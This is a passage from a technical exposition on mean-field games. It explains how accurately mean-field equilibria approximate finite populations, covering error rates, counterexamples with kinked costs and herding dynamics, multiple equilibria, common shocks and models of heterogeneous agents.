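The f′ term comes from the driver's own car, and the f″ term comes from fluctuations, which don't cancel completely when the cost is curved. Both are of order 1/N. The same reasoning applies over several steps if rewards and transition probabilities are smooth functions of the population distribution, so the finite-population error for a fixed horizon is also of order 1/N.

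The error shrinks at a different rate when the delay function has a kink. Suppose that the delay on A is max(0, x − 1/2), where x is the share of drivers using it, and that B never has a delay. If every driver chooses by tossing a fair coin, the mean-field model has x = 1/2 and no delay on either road, so this is a mean-field equilibrium. With finitely many drivers, more than half sometimes choose A and are delayed, and the days when fewer choose it bring no compensating benefit.

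For large N, the share x is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), and the average of its excess over 1/2 is 0.4 times that, or 0.2/√N. A driver who tosses a coin incurs this penalty half the time, and a driver who always takes B never does, so the gain from switching to B is about 0.1/√N.

| Drivers | Exploitability with linear costs | Exploitability with the kinked cost |
|---|---|---|
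| 10 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.000033 | 0.0010 |

With ten drivers, the two games are about equally far from equilibrium, but with 10,000 the kinked game is 30 times as far from it as the other. The kinked game's error shrinks as 1/√N, which matches the general bound, so no proof that assumes only a Lipschitz condition can establish a faster rate.

The kink has this effect only because the equilibrium sits exactly on it. In the mean-field model, any share of traffic on A up to 1/2 is an equilibrium. If each of 100 drivers takes A with probability 0.4 instead of 1/2, traffic on A rarely exceeds capacity, and exploitability falls from 0.011 to 0.0002. If they all take B, exploitability is zero. When a mean-field game has several equilibria, some can approximate the same finite population much more accurately than others, so testing more than one is worthwhile.

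### Convergence without a rate

Older results for games in discrete time often show only that the error goes to zero. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky proved this in *Markov–Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2018) for a large class of games with no end date, in which policies may change over time. According to Yardim and colleagues, the theorem requires little more than continuous rewards and dynamics and technical conditions such as compactness. Cui and Koeppl (2021) and Anahtarci and colleagues (2022) later proved similar results for the stationary version.

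Such a theorem guarantees that for any ε, the lifted profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough, but it doesn't give the required N. Continuity alone isn't enough to determine it, as another change to road A shows. If A's cost is the square root of max(0, x − 1/2), it is continuous but rises infinitely steeply just above capacity. The coin-tossing equilibrium then has an exploitability of about 0.145/N^(1/4), or 0.015 with 10,000 drivers, and halving it takes 16 times as many drivers. Replacing the square root with higher roots can make the convergence arbitrarily slow.

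### Continuous states

If the states form a continuum, |S| is infinite and the explicit bounds above no longer apply. The usual replacement for the sampling noise c is the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution of N independent draws and the distribution they come from. On a bounded region with d dimensions, the expected Wasserstein-1 distance shrinks like 1/√N if d = 1, almost as fast if d = 2, and like N^(−1/d) if d is 3 or more.

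The rate is slow because the gaps between agents shrink slowly as their number grows. If 1,000 agents are spread through a three-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the gaps between them are about 0.1 wide. Turning these points into a smooth distribution means moving most of the mass about that far, however evenly the agents are placed. With N agents in d dimensions, the gaps are about N^(−1/d) wide, so halving them takes 8 times as many agents in three dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

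The dimension at which the rate starts to fall depends on the distance used. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which takes the square root of an average of squared distances and so gives more weight to long moves. The paper's bound on this distance is of order N^(−1/4) in fewer than four dimensions and N^(−1/d) in d > 4 dimensions, if extreme states are rare enough.

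One paper studies a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and N followers respond to it, each after a delay that the others don't know. When the dimension d is greater than four, the error is of order N^(−1/d) if the delays take discrete values. If the delays vary continuously, the error shrinks more slowly, at order N^(−2/(3d)), and it shrinks more slowly still if the leader's actions also affect the size of its own random shocks.

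Dimension matters much less if agents respond only to averages. Bensoussan and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/√N in any dimension when the population affects each agent through an average of pairwise effects, because estimating that average doesn't require an accurate estimate of the whole distribution. In the pricing game of Cont and Hu, firms likewise affect each other only through average output, which is a single number. If the firms are independent, it fluctuates by at most the order of 1/√N, however many variables describe each firm.

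Their general theory allows rewards to depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, so actions also count towards d. In the pricing game, each firm has a stock, an output and an order, which makes three dimensions. Restricting each of these to 100 whole-number values makes the game finite but gives a million combinations. The finite bound √(1,000,000/N) is useless until there are more than a million firms, whereas N^(−1/3) is already 0.1 with a thousand. The finite bound is therefore a poor guide to the error on a fine grid, even though that error eventually shrinks at the rate 1/√N.

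### Continuous time and unusual agents

Much of the mathematical literature uses continuous time, where an agent's state follows a stochastic differential equation with random noise and a drift that the agent can influence. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, credit Huang, Malhamé and Caines with the first result for general nonlinear games of this type, an error of order 1/√N. Agents in that model affect each other through averages of pairwise effects, so the rate doesn't depend on the state's dimension.

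In 2013, René Carmona and François Delarue allowed a more general dependence on the distribution. Yardim and colleagues list the resulting rate as N^(−1/(d+4)), which is N^(−1/5) even for a one-dimensional state. Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions later treated strategies that respond to the current state of the game. They used an equation that gives an agent's value as a function of its own state and the population distribution.

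Djete and Touzi point out that nearly all these theorems bound an average gain, which can be small even when a few agents with very unusual starting states gain a lot. They therefore consider each agent's gain given its own starting state and look for a bound that holds for all agents at once.

When starting states have no upper limit, this requirement sometimes can't be met. If the model depends on average stock, a firm that starts with N units, where N is the number of firms, raises the average by one unit however large N is. So Djete and Touzi define an (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium as a profile in which no agent that starts within distance N^δ of the origin can gain more than ε. With 10,000 agents and δ = 0.4, the condition covers everyone within a distance of about 40. The radius grows with N, so the share of agents outside it shrinks to zero.

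They prove that if δ < 1/p, then for any ε > 0 the lifted profile meets this condition once N is large enough. Here p is the order of the Wasserstein distance in their Lipschitz condition. An agent at distance r from the origin contributes r^p/N to the population's average p-th power of distance. At r = N^δ this contribution is N^(δp − 1), which vanishes as N grows only if δp < 1. If the model instead uses a distance capped at 1, a single agent's influence is at most 1/N wherever it starts, so the guarantee covers every agent.

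The theorem holds for a one-period game and for a continuous-time game in which agents control their drift but not their noise. In the one-period game, each agent's outcome may depend on the others' outcomes, so the proof requires that a change in the others' outcomes shift an agent's own outcome by a smaller amount. The starting states needn't be independent draws, as long as their empirical distribution converges as N grows. Djete and Touzi also show that the value each covered agent receives approaches its mean-field value. They give no rates, however, so a modeller can't use the result to determine whether 10,000 agents are enough.

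### Do finite equilibria approach the mean field?

The results so far show that a mean-field equilibrium is approximately an equilibrium of the finite game. This neither implies nor follows from the converse, that equilibria of the finite game are close to a mean-field equilibrium when the population is large.

The road with the kinked cost shows that a policy can be an approximate equilibrium without being close to any exact equilibrium in which all drivers use the same policy. Choosing between A and B by tossing a fair coin is an approximate equilibrium when the number of drivers is large. But if all drivers must use the same probability of taking A, the only exact equilibrium is that nobody takes it. With any positive probability, A would sometimes be over capacity, which would make B strictly better. The exact equilibrium therefore stays at x = 0 as N grows, rather than approaching 1/2.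 If drivers can use different policies, there are exact equilibria that approach 1/2, since any fixed assignment of at most half of the drivers to A is an exact equilibrium.

In this game, every limit of finite-player equilibria is a mean-field equilibrium. This can fail when agents observe the whole population. In Cheng and Jaimungal's waiting game, for example, the finite-player equilibrium depends on everyone reacting to a single early mover.

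The converse is harder to prove, partly because proofs must start from finite equilibria, which may be numerous and asymmetric and usually have no formula. In *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by considering equilibria that minimise a single function. A function Φ of all agents' strategies is an α-potential if, whenever one agent changes its strategy, the change in that agent's cost equals the change in Φ to within α. At a minimum of Φ, no agent can lower its own cost by more than α, so the minimum is an α-Nash equilibrium.

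The original two-road game has an exact potential, with α = 0. If k of the N drivers take A, it is

Φ(k) = (1 + 2 + … + k)/N + 2 · (1 + 2 + … + (N − k))/N

Moving one driver from B to A changes Φ by exactly the change in that driver's travel time. Φ is smallest at k = 7 for ten drivers and k = 67 for a hundred. As N grows, Φ/N approaches x²/2 + (1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 2/3, the mean-field equilibrium.

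Guo and colleagues prove a general version for continuous-time games, including games with random shocks common to all agents. The minimum of Φ/N converges to the minimum of a mean-field control problem, in which a single planner chooses behaviour for the entire population. Strategies that nearly minimise Φ converge to solutions of that problem, at least along subsequences. These solutions are exact mean-field equilibria if α vanishes as N grows, and approximate ones otherwise. The result holds even if the finite games have no exact potential, and Guo and colleagues give an example in which only the limiting game has one.

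The limit may also require randomised strategies even if no agent randomises in the finite equilibria, because when the population splits between actions, a representative agent can reproduce that split only by randomising.

The theorem of Guo and colleagues covers only equilibria that minimise the potential Φ. A finite game may have other equilibria, and the theorem does not guarantee that a mean-field model predicts them.

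## When does a large population still give a poor approximation?

A lifted policy can perform badly even in a large population, although adding agents shrinks the random differences between the population and its mean field. The dynamics may magnify small differences, or rewards may jump at the very point where the population settles. The population may also reach a different equilibrium from the one in the model, or a shock may hit all agents at once.

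### Imbalances that grow

Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states and two actions in which the mean-field policy fails unless N is enormous. It proceeds in rounds of two steps. At the start of a round, each agent is on one of two sides, Left or Right, and chooses action A or B. This takes it to one of four states (LA, LB, RA or RB), which record its side and its action. There it collects a reward and moves to a side for the next round. Its actions have no effect on this move. If a share x of the population was on Left, each agent independently goes to Left with probability

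ω(x) = 1/2 + 8 · (x − 1/2), or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range

Agents therefore follow the majority and overreact. If 51% were on Left, about 58% go there next, and if more than 56.25% were on Left, everyone goes there.

The reward for action A is the share of agents on one's own side, divided by the share on the fuller side. The reward for action B is the share on the opposite side, divided by the same number. Both rewards are 1 when the sides are equal. Two very small extra terms break ties, one by favouring whichever action fewer agents have chosen, so the only mean-field equilibrium is to choose A or B with equal probability. In the mean field, half the population is on each side in every round.

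In a finite population, each agent starts on a random side, so the split is uneven by a proportion of order 1/√N. The table starts from a typical imbalance of one standard deviation and leaves out the randomness added in later rounds, which is small by comparison.

| Round | Fuller side, 1,000 agents | Fuller side, 1 million agents | Fuller side, 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6% | 50.05% | 50.002% |
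| 1 | 62.6% | 50.4% | 50.01% |
| 2 | 100% | 53.2% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 75.6% | 50.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once all agents are on one side, they stay there. From then on, choosing A gives a reward of 1 and choosing B gives 0, so an agent that tosses a coin averages 1/2 per step, and one that always chooses A gets 1. Over 20 steps with a million agents, the total reward is about 6.6 for the agent that tosses a coin and about 9.8 for the one that always chooses A.

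More agents only delay the collapse. The imbalance starts at order 1/√N and grows eightfold per round, so keeping the sides balanced for one more round takes 64 times as many agents. Keeping the fuller side below 55% for all ten rounds would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ agents.

The general theorem is that exploitability in this game is at least proportional to the horizon H unless N is at least of order 2^H. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, and for 40 steps it is about a trillion. These figures leave out constants, which matter a lot here. Apart from the small tie-breaking terms, the explicit inequality in the proof is

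exploitability ≥ H/4 − 24 − (5/9) · log₅ N

With a million agents, the right-hand side is positive only if H is above about 115, although the direct calculation shows large losses at much smaller values of H. The proof uses conservative estimates. It relies on an imbalance growing fivefold per round instead of eightfold, because new noise can partly cancel the imbalance. It also uses an upper bound of 28 for the average number of rounds a million agents take to gather on one side, when about four are typical.

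The finite game isn't hard to play well. Yardim and colleagues note that some policy that stays the same over time has an exploitability per step of at most order log N / H. Always choosing A on either side is such a policy. It is also almost an equilibrium in the mean-field game, where an agent could gain only a tiny tie-breaking bonus by switching. An exact solution of the mean-field game therefore rules out a policy that works in both games, only because of that bonus.

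### Games without an end

In the stationary version, discounting reduces the weight of late rewards, but it may not reduce it enough. Yardim and colleagues modify the game so that the crowd changes sides every round, which makes an even split the only stationary distribution. Their proof relies on an imbalance that at least doubles every two steps. Starting from about 1/√N, it takes about log₂ N steps to reach the whole population. By then the discount factor has reduced the weight of each reward to

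γ^(log₂ N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ))

Up to a constant, this is the lower bound on exploitability. It holds for every γ between 1/√2 (about 0.707) and 1.

| Discount factor γ | Exponent log₂(1/γ) | Increase in N needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 96 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 6 × 10²⁰ times |

With γ = 0.99, increasing the population barely improves the bound. Because the table omits the constants, it shows how the bound changes with N, but not how much an agent could gain in a population of a given size. The theorem also uses a slightly different reward function for each N, because one of the tie-breaking terms has to shrink as N grows.

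### Dynamics that do not amplify

An imbalance can grow only if the population affects how agents move. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) rules out this growth by assuming that transition probabilities do not depend on the population. A deviating agent then moves exactly as it would in the mean-field game, and errors don't build up, as in the earlier example with 10 states and 20 steps. Cont and Hu's pricing game satisfies this assumption because a firm's stock depends only on its own production and orders.

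The approximation also stays accurate when the dynamics depend on the population, provided they dampen imbalances. Suppose the factor 8 in the six-state game is replaced by k and there are 10,000 agents. With k = 0.5, the share on Left fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. With k = 1, the standard deviation grows slowly, to about 5 points after 100 rounds. With k = 1.2, it reaches about 14 points after only 15 rounds.

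A short horizon also limits error growth. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which presents a method for training thousands of agents from recorded data, proves an error bound of order 1/√N, assuming that the horizon times a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics stays below a fixed number c₀. Errors can then grow by a factor of at most e^c₀. If the Lipschitz constant is 0.05, the product is 1 for 20 steps and 10 for 200 steps, so the maximum factor rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000. The bound is useful only when the product is small, and users have to check this for each application.

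### Jumps in the reward

Even in a game with a single decision, fluctuations can cause a lasting error if rewards are discontinuous. Suppose drivers choose between road A, which has a delay of 1 if more than half of them use it and no delay otherwise, and road B, which never has a delay. Choosing by tossing a fair coin is a mean-field equilibrium, because exactly half the traffic takes A and neither road has a delay. But with any even number of drivers, a driver who takes A is delayed half the time. Tossing a coin therefore gives an average delay of 0.25, while always taking B gives none, so the exploitability stays at 0.25 however large the even number of drivers is.

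A safety margin solves the problem, as with the kinked cost. If each driver takes A with probability 0.45, which is also a mean-field equilibrium, exploitability falls from about 0.07 with 100 drivers to about 0.0003 with 1,000.

In other games, the only equilibrium depends on the jump, so there is no margin. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Mean Field Contest with Singularity*, study a contest in which each player watches a private, randomly moving score and decides when to stop. A score that reaches zero stays there. Prizes depend on the final ranking. If the score has no drift, continuing to play is like gambling at fair odds.

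Suppose everyone starts with 1 and the top half of the players win a prize of 2 each. In the only mean-field equilibrium, everyone gambles until they have either 2 or 0. Exactly half reach 2, and the average prize is 1.

With a finite, even number of players, one player can do better by stopping just above 0 when losing and just above 2 when winning. This barely changes the player's odds of winning, but it ranks them ahead of everyone who has lost everything. In half of all contests, the opponents who doubled their score leave at least one prize unclaimed, and this player gets one. The player's expected prize rises from 1 to almost 1.5, however many players there are.

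Nutz and Zhang prove that the mean-field strategy becomes an approximate equilibrium of the contest as the number of players grows if the reward is a continuous function of rank, but not if the reward has any jump. Even with a jump, the exact equilibrium of the finite contest converges to the mean-field equilibrium, so a strategy can be close to an equilibrium and still be easy to beat. In the finite equilibrium, players spread their stopping points continuously and leave no gap to exploit.

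The organiser of such a contest can lose even more. Nutz and Zhang consider an organiser who divides a fixed prize budget to maximise the median player's score. In the mean-field model, the best design gives equal prizes to the top half of players. As the number of players grows, the median score under this design falls to 50% of the score under the best design for the finite contest.

Making the reward continuous restores the guarantee, for example by having the prize fall gradually from 2 to 0 between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the ranking. The transition must still be wide compared with the sampling noise, and this one is wide enough for 10,000 players but not for 100. This fix is valid only if the real rule is gradual or the organiser can make it so, since smoothing only the model leaves the real jump in place.

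Randomness in the dynamics sometimes offsets the effect of a jump in the reward. Nutz and Zhang cite a related contest in which players control how strongly their scores fluctuate but can't reduce the fluctuations to zero. These fluctuations spread the scores smoothly, so the mean-field strategy is approximately an equilibrium despite the jump.

The accuracy of the approximation also depends on the penalty for a small mismatch. In an example from *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (2023), one team does best when exactly 1/√2 of its members are in a certain state. No finite team can achieve this, because 1/√2 is irrational. But the opponents' chance of success grows only with the square of the mismatch, so a large team loses little. If every mismatch carried the full penalty, only an infinite team could avoid it.

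Jumps can also leave the mean-field game with no equilibrium, as an earlier example showed. *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (2021) gives another example, for traffic networks.

Agents' behaviour can change abruptly even if rewards are continuous. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who arrive one at a time, see what share of earlier arrivals chose each option, and pick the best option for their type. On the original two roads, every new driver would take A while A's share is below 2/3 and B once it is above 2/3. A's share settles at 2/3, which is both the mean-field equilibrium and the point where behaviour is discontinuous.

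Vyas and colleagues prove that when there are two actions and payoffs are linear in the shares, the shares always settle at a single point. With three or more actions, they may cycle indefinitely. In an example with three priority levels for a concert queue, the shares cycle when some customers have circular preferences between the levels, even if these customers are a fairly small part of a population that also includes people who avoid crowds. The population may then never settle at an equilibrium, even if one exists, however many people arrive.

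### Several equilibria

Suppose that each agent joins one of two messaging services and gets a payoff equal to the share of agents on the same service. There are three mean-field equilibria: everyone joins the first service, everyone joins the second, or everyone chooses by tossing a fair coin. If all N agents choose by coin toss, both services have the same expected payoff, so the exploitability is exactly zero.

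But if the agents can change their minds after seeing the result, the even split doesn't last. With a million agents, one service typically leads by about a thousand, which is enough for everyone to prefer it. Each service wins half the time. The mean-field model with an even split describes neither outcome, and this failure can't be detected from the model's exploitability, which is low.

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, prove a similar result for a continuous-time game with three equilibria, labelled −1, 0 and 1. As N grows, the equilibrium of the finite game approaches −1 or 1, with probability 1/2 each. The individual agents' noise adds up to a shared disturbance of order 1/√N, which vanishes in the limit but still pushes the population to one side. Equilibrium 0 has the lowest cost for the representative agent, so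 a modeller who chose the lowest-cost equilibrium would choose one that the finite game does not approach.

A population that starts near the dividing point between two equilibria needs more agents before the model reliably predicts which one it will follow. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom find an even chance of −1 or 1 because their population starts exactly at the dividing point, and they note that starting elsewhere would select a single equilibrium. In the two-state game of *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018), the finite-population equilibria also select only one equilibrium of the model. The proof requires an uneven starting split, and its error constant grows without limit as the split approaches one half.

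Some mean-field equilibria have no counterpart among the exact equilibria of the finite game. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, analyse a two-state game in which agents prefer to follow the crowd. The game can have many mean-field equilibria but only one Nash equilibrium for each finite N. Every mean-field equilibrium still gives an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, with an error that vanishes as N grows. Hajek and Livesay conjecture that only stable mean-field equilibria can be limits of the exact finite equilibria. An equilibrium is stable if repeated best responses lead back to it after a small disturbance, which they do not for the even split between messaging services.

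For a game in which players choose when to stop, *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (2018) identifies a "transversality" condition under which a mean-field equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of the finite-player games, and a class of mean-field equilibria that are not such limits. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives examples with two mean-field equilibria, each approached by an equilibrium of the finite-player game as the population grows, but the finite-player game may also have equilibria that approach neither.

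Modelers can address this by looking for more than one equilibrium, disturbing each slightly and seeing whether the population returns to it. These checks are unnecessary if the game is strictly monotone, meaning that crowding lowers rewards, because the equilibrium is then unique. Choosing a messaging service violates this condition because people gain from using the same service as others.

### Shocks that hit everyone

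Random shocks common to all agents can also remove the ambiguity. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's game has only one equilibrium once the model includes a common shock. But if real agents face a common shock that the model omits, it adds a separate error that doesn't average out.

Suppose that road A costs x, as before, but road B costs 1 − x on dry days and 3(1 − x) on wet days, with dry and wet days equally likely. On average B costs 2(1 − x), so a model that ignores the weather gives the familiar equilibrium in which drivers take A with probability 2/3.

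Drivers who can see the weather can do better than randomising. On a dry day the cost is 0.67 on A and 0.33 on B, so a driver saves 0.22 by taking B instead of randomising. On a wet day the cost on B is 1, so a driver saves 0.11 by taking A. The average gain is 0.17, even in an infinite population.

Calculating the mean field conditional on the shock fixes this. Half the traffic should take A on dry days, and three quarters should on wet days. In general, μ becomes random and depends on all the common shocks so far, while each agent's individual noise still averages out. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom use this formulation, where each agent responds to the distribution of the population given the common noise. It can require a lot of computation, because two possible shocks at each of 20 steps produce about a million possible histories. It also requires agents to observe the shock, or at least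 something that depends on it. If the drivers learned about the weather only after choosing a road, the original policy would still work in this example, because costs are linear in the weather factor.

### Are these only worst cases?

Yardim and colleagues say their results identify potential bottlenecks for mean-field games and are not a reason to discard them. A lower bound of this kind proves that the approximation is poor for at least one game, but it doesn't show how common such games are. Few real crowds would turn a lead of one percentage point into a lead of eight within a single round.

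Large populations can behave as the theory predicts in some games. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) tests populations of 20, 100 and 1,000 learning agents on four kinds of payoff, including a model of people choosing where to sit near a beach bar. At the end of training, the most exploitable agent is less exploitable in larger populations. But these games are static, so they don't test the mechanism behind the six-state game, where imbalances can grow over later steps.

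That mechanism can also operate without an extreme reaction. Growth of 20% per round produced an imbalance of about 14 percentage points in 15 rounds with 10,000 agents. The risk of a poor approximation depends on total growth over the horizon and on whether rewards respond to the imbalance. A long game with mild herding may therefore be closer to the worst case than a short game with strong herding.

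A modeller can measure this growth without simulating individual agents by computing the mean field twice under the same fixed policy, with 0.1% of the population moved to a different starting state in the second run. In the six-state game, this shift grows to 0.8 percentage points after one round and 6.4 after two. If a difference grows by a factor G, random fluctuations in a population of N agents will reach roughly G/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for G = 10 and 10,000 agents. Testing several starting states and times is useful because some differences may grow while others die out.

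Simulating the lifted policy with N agents and then with 4N can reveal problems that this calculation misses. If the approximation is working, the differences between runs should roughly halve. If they don't, either a common shock is affecting the agents or the dynamics are still magnifying small imbalances. Runs that fall into two clusters suggest that the population settles at random into one of two equilibria.

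With a capacity limit or other threshold, the approximation's accuracy depends on how far the equilibrium is from the threshold relative to the size of the fluctuations. An equilibrium 5 percentage points below capacity is one standard deviation away with 100 drivers, but ten with 10,000. If the equilibrium is exactly at capacity, the approximation remains poor however many drivers there are.

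## How can a mean-field model represent agents that differ?

In the last two sections, agents mostly had the same rewards and dynamics. In practice, drivers live in different places and firms have different costs. A mean-field model can include such differences in several ways, and the choice affects how well the policy suits each agent and how hard the model is to solve.

Suppose that drivers in the two-road game must make a detour to reach road A. Driver i's detour has length θᵢ, and these lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a share x of the traffic takes A, driver i's trip takes x + θᵢ on A and 2(1 − x) on B, so A is faster for drivers whose detours are shorter than 2 − 3x. The share of such drivers is also 2 − 3x, so in equilibrium x = 2 − 3x, which gives x = 1/2. Drivers with detours below 1/2 take A, the others take B, and nobody has to randomise.

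If every driver instead had the average detour of 1/2, the roads would be equally good when x + 1/2 = 2(1 − x), which again gives x = 1/2, so each driver would toss a coin. This model predicts the traffic correctly but gives almost every real driver a poor policy. For a driver with no detour, A comes to 0.5 and B to 1, so always taking A would save 0.25 on average compared with tossing a coin. Across the real drivers, the possible saving averages 0.125, and adding more drivers doesn't reduce it.

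The main alternatives keep more information about each agent, at a price:

| Construction | What it represents exactly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make the type part of the state | Any differences in rewards or dynamics | More computation and, in general bounds, a slower rate |
| Use one representative per group | Differences between groups | Small groups fluctuate more, and differences within groups disappear |
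| Average all agents into one | Only identical agents | Everyone gets the same policy |
| Describe who affects whom with a graphon | Differences in connections as well as in types | Each agent needs many contacts |
| Keep one large agent separate | That agent's influence on the crowd | The mean field becomes random |

### Making the type part of the state

An agent's state can be the pair (s, θ), where s changes as before and θ never changes. The probability of moving from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′) is then

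p_θ(s′ | s, a, μ) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise

The mean field μ becomes a distribution over such pairs, and the policy gives action probabilities for each pair. All agents now follow the same rules, because the rules take θ as an input. The game is symmetric again, so the earlier definition of equilibrium applies unchanged. In the detour example, the policy is to take A if θ is below 1/2, so each driver needs to know only their own detour.

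This construction is exact in an infinite population, but it takes more computation. Since types never change, a solver can do backward induction separately for each type, so the work grows in proportion to the number of types. If each of the five cost coefficients in the pricing game can take ten values, there are 100,000 types. The earlier example with 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps needed about 2.5 million multiplications, and 100,000 types would raise that to about 250 billion.

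The guarantee for finite populations can also weaken. Cont and Hu point out that if states and actions have d dimensions and types have d_θ, the general bound on the distance between the empirical distribution and the mean field may worsen from N^(−1/d) to N^(−1/(d + d_θ)). In the pricing game, the five cost coefficients raise the dimension from three to eight. With 1,000 firms, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.42, ignoring constants, and halving it takes 256 times as many firms instead of 8 times.

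This penalty applies to estimating the full joint distribution of states, actions and types, but agents often don't respond to that full distribution. In the pricing game, a firm's reward depends on how much its competitors produce, whatever their costs are. The firms' stocks also evolve independently. Cont and Hu's lemma on empirical distributions allows independent agents to follow different distributions, so it gives the three-dimensional rate here, provided the model uses the actual types of the N firms. The faster 1/√N rate for average output still holds.

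### Fixed types and random types

The types in a model may be a list of the actual agents' parameters or a distribution from which those parameters are drawn at random. Both versions lead to the same infinite-population game but to different finite-population games. In Laurière's example with groups, a modeller may want exactly N_k agents of type k, but random draws give that number only on average.

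In a group of 100 drivers, each driver's detour is an independent random draw from the range 0 to 1. Drivers know only their own detours, and each takes road A if their detour is below 1/2. To any driver, each of the others is equally likely to be on either road. The only error then comes from the driver's own car, and nobody can gain more than 1/(2N), or 0.005, by switching roads.

Once drawn, however, the types are fixed. Suppose 55 of the 100 drivers have detours below 1/2, one standard deviation more than the expected 50. The travel time on road A is then 0.55 plus the detour. A driver whose detour is just under 1/2 takes 1.05 on A and would take 0.92 on B. Anyone who knows the actual population can see that this driver would gain 0.13 by switching, which is 26 times the earlier figure. This gain shrinks only like 1/√N. The average gain is much smaller, about 0.009, because only about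 14 drivers are close enough to the cutoff to gain anything, and it shrinks like 1/N.

A modeller who knows the 100 detours can remove most of this error by putting their actual distribution into the model. If the detours are evenly spaced within each half of the range, the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.465. But the modeller then has to know everyone's type and solve the game again when the population changes.

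*Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) separates the two sources of error in a model of financial trading. When a stock index changes its members, index funds have to buy the added stocks and sell the removed ones. Other traders try to profit by trading ahead of them. In the model, these traders have the same costs but disagree about which stocks will join the index, so a trader's type is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. They affect each other only through prices, which respond to the average trading rate.

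In the mean-field game, traders follow schedules that depend on their own beliefs, the average belief π̄ in the assumed population, the time, and the announcement once it comes. They don't have to observe other traders' holdings or know exactly how many competitors there are. For n actual traders with average belief π̄ₙ, the error depends on

εₙ = 1/n + ‖π̄ₙ − π̄‖

The first term comes from having finitely many traders, and the second is the gap between the actual and the assumed average belief. The equilibrium trading rates, holdings and price effects in the finite game differ from the mean-field ones by at most a constant times εₙ. If all traders use the mean-field schedules, none can gain more than a constant times εₙ² by deviating.

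If the beliefs are random draws, the gap is of order 1/√n, so the possible gain is of order 1/n. If the beliefs are fixed and their average matches the assumed one to order 1/n, the gain is only of order 1/n². For 100 traders, ignoring constants, these gains are 0.01 and 0.0001.

The gain is of order εₙ² rather than εₙ because trading costs are quadratic, so a trading rate that differs from the best one by a small amount ε adds only about ε² to the cost. A driver near the cutoff can gain an amount of order 1/√N because drivers choose between separate roads and can't be off by a small amount.

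The bound covers every trader individually, but it assumes that all traders start without holdings and prices start undisturbed. Fiechtner and Blanchet don't claim that the schedules remain close to optimal after someone has deviated.

In their model, if traders disagree more while the average belief stays the same, they trade more with each other, but prices and the group's total holdings don't change. As with the average driver, a model with a single trader who holds the average belief would therefore predict prices correctly but most individual trades incorrectly.

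### One distribution for each group

If there are only K types, agents of the same type form a group, and the model becomes a multi-population mean-field game. Group k has its own policy πᵏ and its own distribution μᵏ, which evolves according to

μᵏₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μᵏₜ(s) · πᵏₜ(a | s) · pᵏ(s′ | s, a, μ¹ₜ, …, μᴷₜ), summed over all states s and actions a

In equilibrium, each πᵏ is optimal for a member of group k when all K distributions stay fixed. Laurière shows that in an infinite population, this is the same as making the group number part of the state.

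Writing a separate distribution for each group makes it easy to model agents that respond differently to different groups. For example, a cyclist may mind a nearby lorry more than a nearby bicycle. Agents are then no longer anonymous, because their group affects how others respond to them, but members of the same group remain interchangeable.

In one of Laurière's examples, agents are penalized for moving and for being far from a target. The target for group k is proportional to Σ w_kℓ · m_ℓ, where m_ℓ is the average position of group ℓ and the weight w_kℓ measures its effect on group k. An agent at position x then moves at a velocity proportional to −(pₖ·x + rₖ), where pₖ and rₖ vary over time. Each pₖ solves an equation that doesn't involve the other groups. The averages m₁, …, m_K and the coefficients r₁, …, r_K have to be found together, because the averages are known at the start and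 the coefficients at the end. Ten groups give 20 linked equations, however many agents there are.

Small groups can make a mean-field model less accurate for a finite population. Cont and Hu's bound weights each group's sampling error by how strongly others respond to that group. Suppose that 25 of 10,000 vehicles are ambulances, each choosing between roads A and B by coin toss. The share of ambulances on A varies by about 10 percentage points. If drivers respond only to total traffic, this shifts A's share of the total by just 0.025 points. If everyone makes way for ambulances, drivers respond to the full 10-point variation, and adding ordinary drivers won't reduce it.

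Grouping is exact when the members of each group are identical, and otherwise it adds a heterogeneity error. In the detour example, splitting the drivers at a detour of 1/2 gives two groups with average detours of 0.25 and 0.75. The first group takes A and the second takes B, which is right for every driver, but only because the equilibrium cutoff also happens to be 1/2.

### Averaging all agents into one

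Sometimes there is no obvious list of types, only a simulator in which N agents behave differently. In *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yardim and He (2024) show how to build what they call an induced mean-field game from any such finite game.

An agent's reward may depend on exactly which other agents are in which states and take which actions. Yardim and He average this reward over all the ways of reassigning the other agents' states and actions among them. After this "symmetrization", the reward depends only on how many others are in each state and take each action.

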